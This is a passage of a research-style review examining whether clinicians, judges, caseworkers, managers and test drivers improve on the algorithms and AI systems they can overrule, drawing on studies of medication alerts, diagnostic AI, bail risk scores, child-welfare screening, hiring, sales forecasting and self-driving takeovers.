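The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, although none came to harm. That is roughly one delay for every 50 of the 194 hard-stop alerts, and an easy override would have avoided these delays. The hard stop also prevented about 85 more orders than the usual procedure would have. But the trial mainly measured whether clinicians re-entered the order within ten minutes, so we don't know how many bleeds were prevented by stopping those 85 orders. Without that number, we can't say whether clinicians' freedom to override this alert made patients safer.

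### Does filtering the alerts help?

If most alerts are bad, the obvious remedy is to show fewer of them. But override precision is a poor measure of whether this works. It falls when a filter removes mistaken alerts, even if clinicians judge the remaining ones as well as before.

An alert filter trained on clinicians' past dismissals could repeat their mistakes. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes a machine-learning model trained on two years of Vanderbilt University Medical Center records to predict which alerts users will dismiss. The researchers used it to suggest improvements to the alert rules, but a hospital could go further and hide whatever clinicians usually dismiss. In the outpatient study, such a filter would have hidden kidney alerts about as readily as allergy alerts.

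Most published filters are far from routine use. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) identified ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital alerts. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and none of the studies tested a system on outside data. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a newer prototype, HELIOT, which combines the patient's allergy history with whether they have tolerated the drug before. HELIOT outperformed conventional rules, but the test used synthetic patients.

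*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware, a commercial product, produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than an Israeli hospital's older system and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". That could mean eight times as many in total or per alert. If it is per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 92%, and the hospital would need to know whether the lost changes had been worth making. In a separate study of MedAware at two Boston medical centres, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid. That is far better than the allergy alerts above, but this measures the quality of the alerts, not how well clinicians respond to them.

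The best evidence for filtering comes from a trial of a simpler approach, in which experts chose the alerts. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations, and patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. Four of the units had previously shown no interaction alerts, so part of the improvement may have come from adding alerts rather than removing low-risk ones. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, including this trial. Of these studies, 84% found that alerts improved prescribing, but only five of the ten that tested interaction alerts alone did.

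These studies show whether the software helps clinicians, but they don't test whether a clinician's judgment improves on the software. The studies of machine-learning filters also don't establish whether clinicians became better at telling sound alerts from mistaken ones. To find out, researchers would have to review accepted and overridden alerts from before and after the filter was introduced, along with a sample of the alerts it removed.

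## Do doctors improve on a diagnostic AI they can overrule?

Unlike most studies of medication alerts, some experiments on diagnosis show how well the software does by itself, because they test doctors alone, an AI alone, and doctors with the AI on the same cases. In the first two described below, doctors gained little from an AI that outperformed most of them. Breast-screening panels were good at dismissing an AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed many cancers it had flagged.

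### Chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI's probabilities were based only on the X-ray, and the researchers planted no errors in them.

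Five experienced chest radiologists set the correct answers, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.85. This means that, given a random patient with an abnormality and a random patient without one, the AI would assign the first a higher probability of abnormality 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a participant's judgement would have scored 0.88, so the participants' judgement could have improved on the AI's predictions.

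In practice, seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Most of the radiologists would have done better by following the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of disease) are a weighted sum of the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own. An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1, after discounting any part of the AI's evidence that overlaps with their own. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight close to 1 and the AI's a lower weight, and they did not discount the overlap.

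Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI, relying on the same shadow, also puts them at 3 to 1. If the radiologist treats the two estimates as independent evidence and multiplies them, the result is odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of disease, when the shadow justifies only 75%.

Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own judgment correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who see it. Paying participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Longer practice with the AI might help, since participants had seen only 50 example cases before starting.

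### Language models and written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

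The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial was small, and according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, its results are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain from giving doctors the model.

The doctors may have rejected good advice, but they also had to work out what to ask. Some may have written poor prompts and never received the answers that GPT-4 gave when the researchers prompted it. Others may have held on to their first impressions. According to the review, the trial tested none of these explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and its users came from bad overrides.

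GPT-4 was more useful to doctors deciding what to do next for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources.

In at least one experiment, doctors improved on the AI they were using. *LungDiag* tested an AI that diagnoses respiratory diseases from health records, using 110 records and nine specialists. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong diagnoses. The best specialist scored 0.541 alone, the AI scored 0.745, and specialists with the AI scored 0.834.

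One possible reason is that the AI's three most likely diagnoses together scored 0.927, much higher than its first choice alone. Picking from a good shortlist is much easier for a specialist than finding the mistake in a single answer. The reported significance tests compare assisted specialists with unassisted ones, not with the AI, so the evidence that assisted specialists outperformed the AI is weaker than the scores suggest.

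### When the advice is deliberately wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six fictional cases, with the option of consulting suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors.

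Doctors offered the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the average difference among those who consulted it was about 20 points.

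The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from good suggestions raising scores in one group rather than bad ones lowering scores in the other.

All the participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that length didn't make them immune to bad advice. The X-ray experiment gives little evidence that more experienced doctors would resist it better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted how much the AI's help would change their performance. However, that analysis concerns the AI's ordinary predictions, and experience could matter more when the advice is badly wrong.

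### Panels that overrule an AI in breast screening

In British breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram separately and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, an arbitration panel makes the final decision. Some centres also send the panel every case that both readers would recall.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined replacing the second reader with an AI built by Google. The AI read past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from the original pairs of human readers and some from a human reader paired with the AI. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

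The researchers knew which women developed cancer over roughly the next three years, so they could check the panel's dismissals as well as its recalls. This largely avoids the selective labels problem. The figures below for cancers that the AI flagged are approximations calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Women flagged by the AI | Number flagged | Dismissed by the panel | Share dismissed |
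|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found from symptoms before the next screening | 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 68 | 52 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The panel almost always kept the AI's flag when the original readers had also found the cancer. But it dismissed flags for cancers that were found only later about as often as it dismissed false alarms, so it essentially could not tell those correct flags from mistaken ones.

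Some of those flags may have been correct only by chance. Of the 93 women with cancer whose flags the panel dismissed, the researchers knew the tumour's location in 84. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, so a recall might not have led doctors to the tumour. In another 20, it had marked the right place and at least one wrong one, which may have made the right mark less convincing.

The panel made 2,307 rescues and 93 breaks, for an override precision of 96%. Compared with recalling every woman the AI flagged, the panel does more good than harm unless dismissing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which many people would say it is. If we count only the 48 dismissed cases in which the AI had correctly located at least one cancer, the threshold rises to about 48 times. These comparisons treat all breaks as equally harmful, although a cancer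 that surfaces a few months later may be very different from one found three years later.

Panels also dismiss many of the flags raised by human readers. With two human readers, at least one had flagged about 14% of the later cancers, but only 6% were still flagged after the panel's decisions. With one human reader and the AI, the share fell from 33% to 8%. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* studied screening without AI and found that women whom a panel had cleared after discussion were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared.

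A hospital deciding whether to adopt the AI would need to compare the human-AI arrangement with two human readers. After arbitration, the human-AI arrangement caught 49.2% of all cancers, including the later ones, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women. Two human readers caught 48.0% and cleared 96.5%. The AI therefore didn't lead to noticeably earlier detection, but Warren and colleagues estimate that it cut total reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though arbitrations rose by 53%.

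The researchers suggest that clearer explanations of the AI's flags could help panels keep more of the correct ones. But Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's recommendation sometimes did more harm than good. In it, primary care doctors and members of the public judged images of skin lesions with the AI's help.

It is harder to tell in live screening whether doctors are right to dismiss an AI's flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a service that used an AI as an additional reader. The AI flagged 1,345 cases for senior readers to check, and they recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The researchers conclude that the readers were "willing and able to critically assess and quickly override the AI opinion".

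The readers were willing to overrule the AI, since they dismissed 96% of its flags. To know whether they were right to, we would have to follow up the 1,290 women they didn't recall. Of the women they did recall, 20% had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%, but that doesn't show how many of the others had cancer. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, the AI flagged 896 cases and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. Raising the threshold could therefore have removed a third of the flags without any human judgement, though it would have missed one cancer.

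### Overruling a much more accurate machine

The case for overruling gets weaker as the accuracy gap grows. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask about a patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard simulated cases. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

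The study didn't let doctors overrule the system, but its scores allow an estimate of what would happen if they always insisted on their own diagnosis. Suppose that on the hard cases the doctor's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Then the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64), while the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). The doctor would replace a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one nearly nine times for every AI mistake they corrected. On the emergency cases the ratio would be about 4.5 to 1. If the doctor and the AI were equally accurate, it would be 1 to 1.

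The independence assumption has a limited effect on this result. Even if doctors were right in every hard case that the AI got wrong, there would still be almost four breaks per rescue.

A doctor may still have good reason to overrule such a system, but disagreement alone is a poor one. Under the independence assumption, when one of the two is right, the doctor needs a further reason strong enough to shift the odds in their favour by a factor of about nine. A test result that the AI never received might be strong enough, but a general feeling that the diagnosis is wrong probably isn't.

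The doctors in the study worked alone, without specialist colleagues. Specialists working in their own field might narrow the gap with the AI, and would then need less justification for overruling it.

### Information that only the doctor has

Defenders of medical oversight can reply that real patients provide information that test cases lack. A doctor can see that someone looks much sicker than their blood tests suggest, or learn something in conversation that nobody wrote down.

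The X-ray experiment provides some evidence that radiologists have information the AI's predictions lack. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the correct answers. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists also gave higher estimates to those who had an abnormality. But 4% is a modest gain, and some of it may reflect shared information rather than better diagnosis, because the experts who set the correct answers had read the same histories.

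This advantage also depends on what the AI can read. The X-ray system worked only from images, whereas a language model can read a patient's notes. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed doctors on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. The AI's lead therefore extends to real patients, although a written record leaves out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

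Extra information can also lead doctors to overrule an AI wrongly. Google's breast-screening AI didn't use a woman's earlier mammograms, but the panel could. Earlier images were available for 75% of the cancers that the AI flagged and the panel wrongly dismissed, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases involving the AI. In about two-thirds of the dismissed cancers with earlier images, readers said the images had affected their decision. Seeing no change since the last scan may falsely reassure a reader. But comparing scans may also have helped the panel dismiss many false alarms, so its overall effect could still be good.

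Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent evaluations. This should show whether the gap between the AI and doctors narrows when the doctors see real patients. But the doctors will work independently of the AI, as in any silent trial, so the study won't test how well they overrule it.

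## Do judges, caseworkers and managers improve on the algorithms they can overrule?

Courts, child-welfare agencies and companies let staff overrule algorithms for much the same reason hospitals do: the person handling a case may have information the software lacks. In some of these organisations, many people do the same job with the same algorithm, so researchers can also test whether some overseers are better than others, and in bail decisions they have found large differences.

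### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law let them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, so their prediction task was unusually clear.

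A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it is too strict in general, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her predictions. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

Judges got their cases more or less at random, so the researchers can use the extrapolation described earlier. For all defendants below a certain risk score, they extend the line from stricter to more lenient judges until it reaches a release rate of 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of the total, and 14.7% for all defendants.

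The researchers repeat this for other cut-off scores to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. When they compare each judge with these estimates, they adjust for luck, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share of people. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery would have. This last figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

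The averages suggest that judges detained people who were safer than the ones they released, which is how even an experienced judge could do worse than a lottery. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Out of 1,000 defendants, that makes about 132 cases of misconduct. Releasing everyone would have led to an estimated 147. The 170 detained defendants would therefore have added only 15 cases, a rate of about 9%. But the estimate of 147 could easily be off by 20 in either direction, which would put the rate among the detained anywhere between zero and about 21%.

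The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the algorithm beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The figure was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated social cost, to allow for the possibility that judges cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. The result depends on the random assignment of cases, without which the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

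### What the better judges did differently

Most estimates for individual judges were too noisy to grade each judge, but luck did not explain all the differences between them. When a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the rate in the second half was about 0.7 points above it on average. The researchers therefore sorted the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group.

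The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and the defendants in those cases looked alike on the facts the algorithm used. The researchers found no clear link between skill and a judge's experience, gender, race, politics or legal background. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics on only 62 judges, so this could be a coincidence.

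The more skilled and less skilled judges differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm didn't use. The researchers trained one model per group to imitate its decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The more skilled judges did better than their model and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information seems to have helped the first group and hurt the second. Luck probably exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers grouped the judges by their results.

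The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

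Less skilled judges also reacted more to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. The more skilled judges hardly changed.

The more skilled judges were also more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim, and less likely to demand money. If these conditions prevent misconduct, some of the judges' advantage may come from choosing better conditions rather than from making better predictions. The judges would still be improving on the algorithm, which recommended at most regular check-ins for people it would release.

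The same ambiguity is a much bigger problem for research on parole. In Assamidanov and Powell's *Striking a Balance* (2023), parolees in Georgia had fewer new arrests when officers supervised them more strictly than an algorithm recommended. But officers chose whom to supervise more strictly, and closer supervision may itself reduce crime, so the result doesn't show that they chose the right people.

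The bail judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. They usually decided before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Overseers who gather their own evidence might do better.

### A trial that seems to disagree

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, appears to support the opposite conclusion. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a risk-scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), would have made decisions worse. The PSA uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without a deposit.

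The trial also tested whether the tool helped the judge. Among 1,891 first arrests, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Even the best simple rule the researchers found for when to show the recommendation would have cut errors by only about 1 percentage point.

Cases where the tool and the judge disagreed allow a rough comparison. In the hearings where the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation, only the tool recommended cash in 195 cases, and only the judge required it in another 89. The outcomes of those 89 cases are unknown.

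Even if the tool was right in all 89, it would have to be right in at least 53 of the other 195, or 27%, to match the judge overall. Only 5% of all defendants in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime, so if violent crime is the outcome, the tool almost certainly made more mistakes than the judge. The comparison is much closer for missed court dates (18%) and new arrests of any kind (25%).

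Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning that also draws on the random assignment and defendants' characteristics. They found that the tool would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge, whichever outcome they used. When the outcome was violent crime, the tool's overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

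An error rate that counts both kinds of mistake equally favors leniency when misconduct is rare. The judge demanded cash in 25% of these hearings, while the tool would have done so in 36%. For violent crime, never demanding cash would have produced a lower error rate than the judge's, unless more than half of the people asked for cash would otherwise have been arrested for a violent crime. The judge's advantage over the tool may therefore reflect leniency as much as an ability to identify risky defendants.

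The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. The test used only one prompt and a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how current models would do.

The two bail studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
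|---|---|---|
| Tool | The city's own risk score | The PSA |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Misconduct | Missed court date or new arrest, combined | Missed court date, new arrest and new violent arrest, separately |
| Decision-makers | 62 judges, with estimates of how they vary | One average result |
| Strictness of the algorithm | Matched to each judge | As the tool recommends |

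The last difference matters most. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released. A judge who detains 100 people, 20 of them correctly, makes 160 mistakes: 80 needless detentions and 80 releases that end in misconduct. Following an algorithm that recommends detaining the same number, 30 of them correctly, would produce 140 mistakes. If its designers set a stricter threshold, so that it recommends detaining 300 people, 60 of them correctly, following it would produce 280. The algorithm identifies risky defendants better than the judge does, but a court that followed its stricter recommendations would make many more mistakes than the judge.

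So the studies don't necessarily conflict. A court that can choose its own threshold should care most about whether a judge or a tool is better at ranking defendants by risk, as in the mid-Atlantic study. The comparison in the Wisconsin trial matters for courts that have to take a tool's recommendations as they come.

Only a few people may have made the decisions in the Wisconsin trial, and they could have been unusually good, like the 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic study. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding with and without the PSA, but the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. The Wisconsin analysis also used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it mainly as an illustration of their method. The mid-Atlantic study is therefore better evidence about judges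 in general, although it covers only one city.

### Child-welfare calls with the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a planted-error test. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 based on government records. If the predicted risk of a child ending up in care was high enough, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

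For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

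They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When cases were labelled for mandatory investigation, workers overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with 34% of all such labels. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that they noticed overestimates.

A family with a correctly low score may still need help, so the researchers also looked at what happened after an investigation, when a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the rest. This suggests the hotline workers had good reason to investigate. But the social workers may have relied on the same family history, and nobody visited the families whom the hotline workers chose not to investigate.

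These errors were also unusually easy to catch. The fault often left facts about a family's past out of the calculation, but the workers could still see them in the county's records. They had also heard the call, which the tool had not used, and many had learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start after a tool arrives would do as well. The study shows that people can catch errors when a tool has lost information they still have, but not that they would improve on a tool that was working properly, because the researchers didn't compare the workers' decisions with those the correct scores alone would have produced.

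### Hiring managers who make exceptions

Hiring resembles bail in that nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. They compared managers with one another so that they didn't have to judge each exception to the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse hires on average.

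How long a person stays is a natural measure of a good hire in this kind of work. NBER's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, reports that relying on test scores identifies longer-staying workers better than giving managers discretion. But a manager might accept a shorter stay in return for a better worker. Managers who often overrule the scores may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be harder to work for, so their staff leave sooner.

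In the bail study, the judges who overrode the algorithm most often were not clearly worse than the others. This is a reason not to treat frequent overriding as a sign of bad judgement, as an organisation might after reading the hiring study.

### Sales forecasts that managers adjust

Overrides are much easier to evaluate in sales forecasting. Software produces a forecast, a manager adjusts it, and the company later sees the actual sales whichever forecast it used, so there is no selective labels problem. If the company keeps the original forecast, it can check whether each adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

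A manager's adjustment helps if it moves the forecast in the right direction by less than twice the software's error. If the software predicts 600 units and the company sells 640, raising the forecast by anything under 80 makes it more accurate. Raising it by 100 makes it worse, even though the manager was right that sales would be higher.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a food company, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. At the companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points.

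That modest gain varied widely with the size of the adjustment. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones made little difference or, as *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports, often reduced it. The likely reason is that managers have to explain a large adjustment if it goes wrong, so they usually wait for solid information, such as news of a promotion that is missing from the software's data. Forecasters often seemed to make small adjustments to show that they were doing their job.

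If this explanation is right, larger adjustments tend to help more only because managers save them for when they know something important, so telling managers to make bigger adjustments wouldn't help.

Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to help than raising it, and at the three non-retail companies, more than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if these companies had allowed only downward adjustments, accuracy would have improved by over 20 points instead of 3.6. A company that adopted this rule might gain less, because the researchers derived it from the same forecasts they used to test it. The rule would also stop managers from raising a forecast for a promotion that really would increase sales.

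The adjustments may also have helped partly because the software's forecasts were poor, which left managers more to correct. Some companies fitted their statistical methods to only six months of sales, which is too little to reveal a seasonal pattern.

Upward adjustments by the retailer's forecasters roughly doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, rather than how much the shop would probably sell, so a figure well above actual sales could be sensible. Before concluding that an overseer is making things worse, we should check that they are trying to achieve what we are measuring. The bail study is stronger on this point because the law specified what judges should aim for, and the results held up under several definitions of misconduct.

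### When does private information help?

Economists use "private information" to mean what the overseer knows and the algorithm doesn't. It justifies an override only if it predicts the outcome and the overseer gives it roughly the right weight. In the bail study, an out-of-state address was private information, and judges who relied on it did worse.

The hotline workers and the best-informed forecasters could often point to a specific, relevant fact missing from the machine's calculation, such as a family's earlier contact with the county or a promotion planned for next month. Most of the bail judges seem to have lacked this advantage. An override based on a missing fact is easier to trust than one based on a different reading of facts the machine already used. Even the more skilled bail judges gained nothing from reading those facts differently, since the model that imitated how they used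 the facts did slightly worse than the algorithm.

Organisations could therefore ask overseers to name the fact behind each override and check whether the algorithm already takes it into account. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every adjustment. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

Recording the reason for an override is useful mainly because someone can later check it against results. People can find a plausible explanation for almost anything, including random swings in sales, and hospital doctors often pick a meaningless reason just to dismiss an alert. If a company finds that adjustments for promotions usually help and adjustments for "market conditions" usually don't, it can keep the first and question the second.

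Deciding which overseers to trust is harder. A court could in principle let only its better judges overrule the algorithm, since judges' past performance partly predicts their future performance. But the court would need hundreds of cases per judge, assigned more or less at random, and many estimates of individual judges' performance would still be too imprecise to act on. Override rates and years of experience wouldn't help the court choose, because neither clearly distinguished the better judges from the rest.

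## What do takeovers by drivers, remote operators and pilots show?

Human oversight can be tested more directly in self-driving cars than in courts, because engineers can simulate what would have happened without a takeover. Waymo did this for a year of takeovers, and its figures suggest that test drivers prevented more collisions than they caused, even though fewer than one takeover in 1,000 prevented a collision.

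### Why counting takeovers doesn't measure safety

From 2014, California made companies report every year on their test cars' disengagements, the moments when a person takes over from the automated system. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog lists these figures for 2025:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
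| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) released the data, it warned that the reports are not designed for comparing companies (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026), so they do not establish that Zoox's cars were three times as safe as Waymo's. The reports also leave out cars running under a commercial permit, which is how Waymo carries most of its passengers.

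Companies have never counted disengagements the same way, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called them a "messy statistic". Even official descriptions of the old rule differ. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as a response to a technical failure or to a situation in which safety required a person to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company using the first definition could report far fewer disengagements than one using the second.

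The number of disengagements also rises when test drivers are more careful. Suppose two companies run identical cars, and one tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure. That company will report more disengagements and probably have fewer crashes. A company that wanted a lower number could tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Finally, a simple count of disengagements doesn't separate serious ones from minor ones. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the automated system of a Pony.ai test car, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a sign. That event adds one to the count, as does a driver taking over to give a cyclist extra room.

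California's regulators first tried to fix disengagement reports by collecting more data. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports of nearly all disengagements, including those that a company's simulations later showed to be unnecessary. The companies objected that disengagements don't measure safety. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department accepted their argument and dropped the reports altogether.

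The new rules became official on 28 April 2026, although California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) notes that some provisions take effect later. Companies must now report crashes, miles travelled, system failures that made a test driver take over, and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. For test cars, they must also report hard braking on faster roads.

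These measures should provide more information about the cars, but they provide little about the people supervising them. A test driver who takes over because the car has misjudged a gap may have nothing to report if no part of the system has malfunctioned. And a report that a driver took over after a failure doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

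*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimates what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over.

1. Engineers take the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of takeover, along with its sensor recordings. They then run the software that was on the car that day to see where it would have gone.
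2. They check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted. The model allows for reaction time and for the limits of braking and steering.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car hit.

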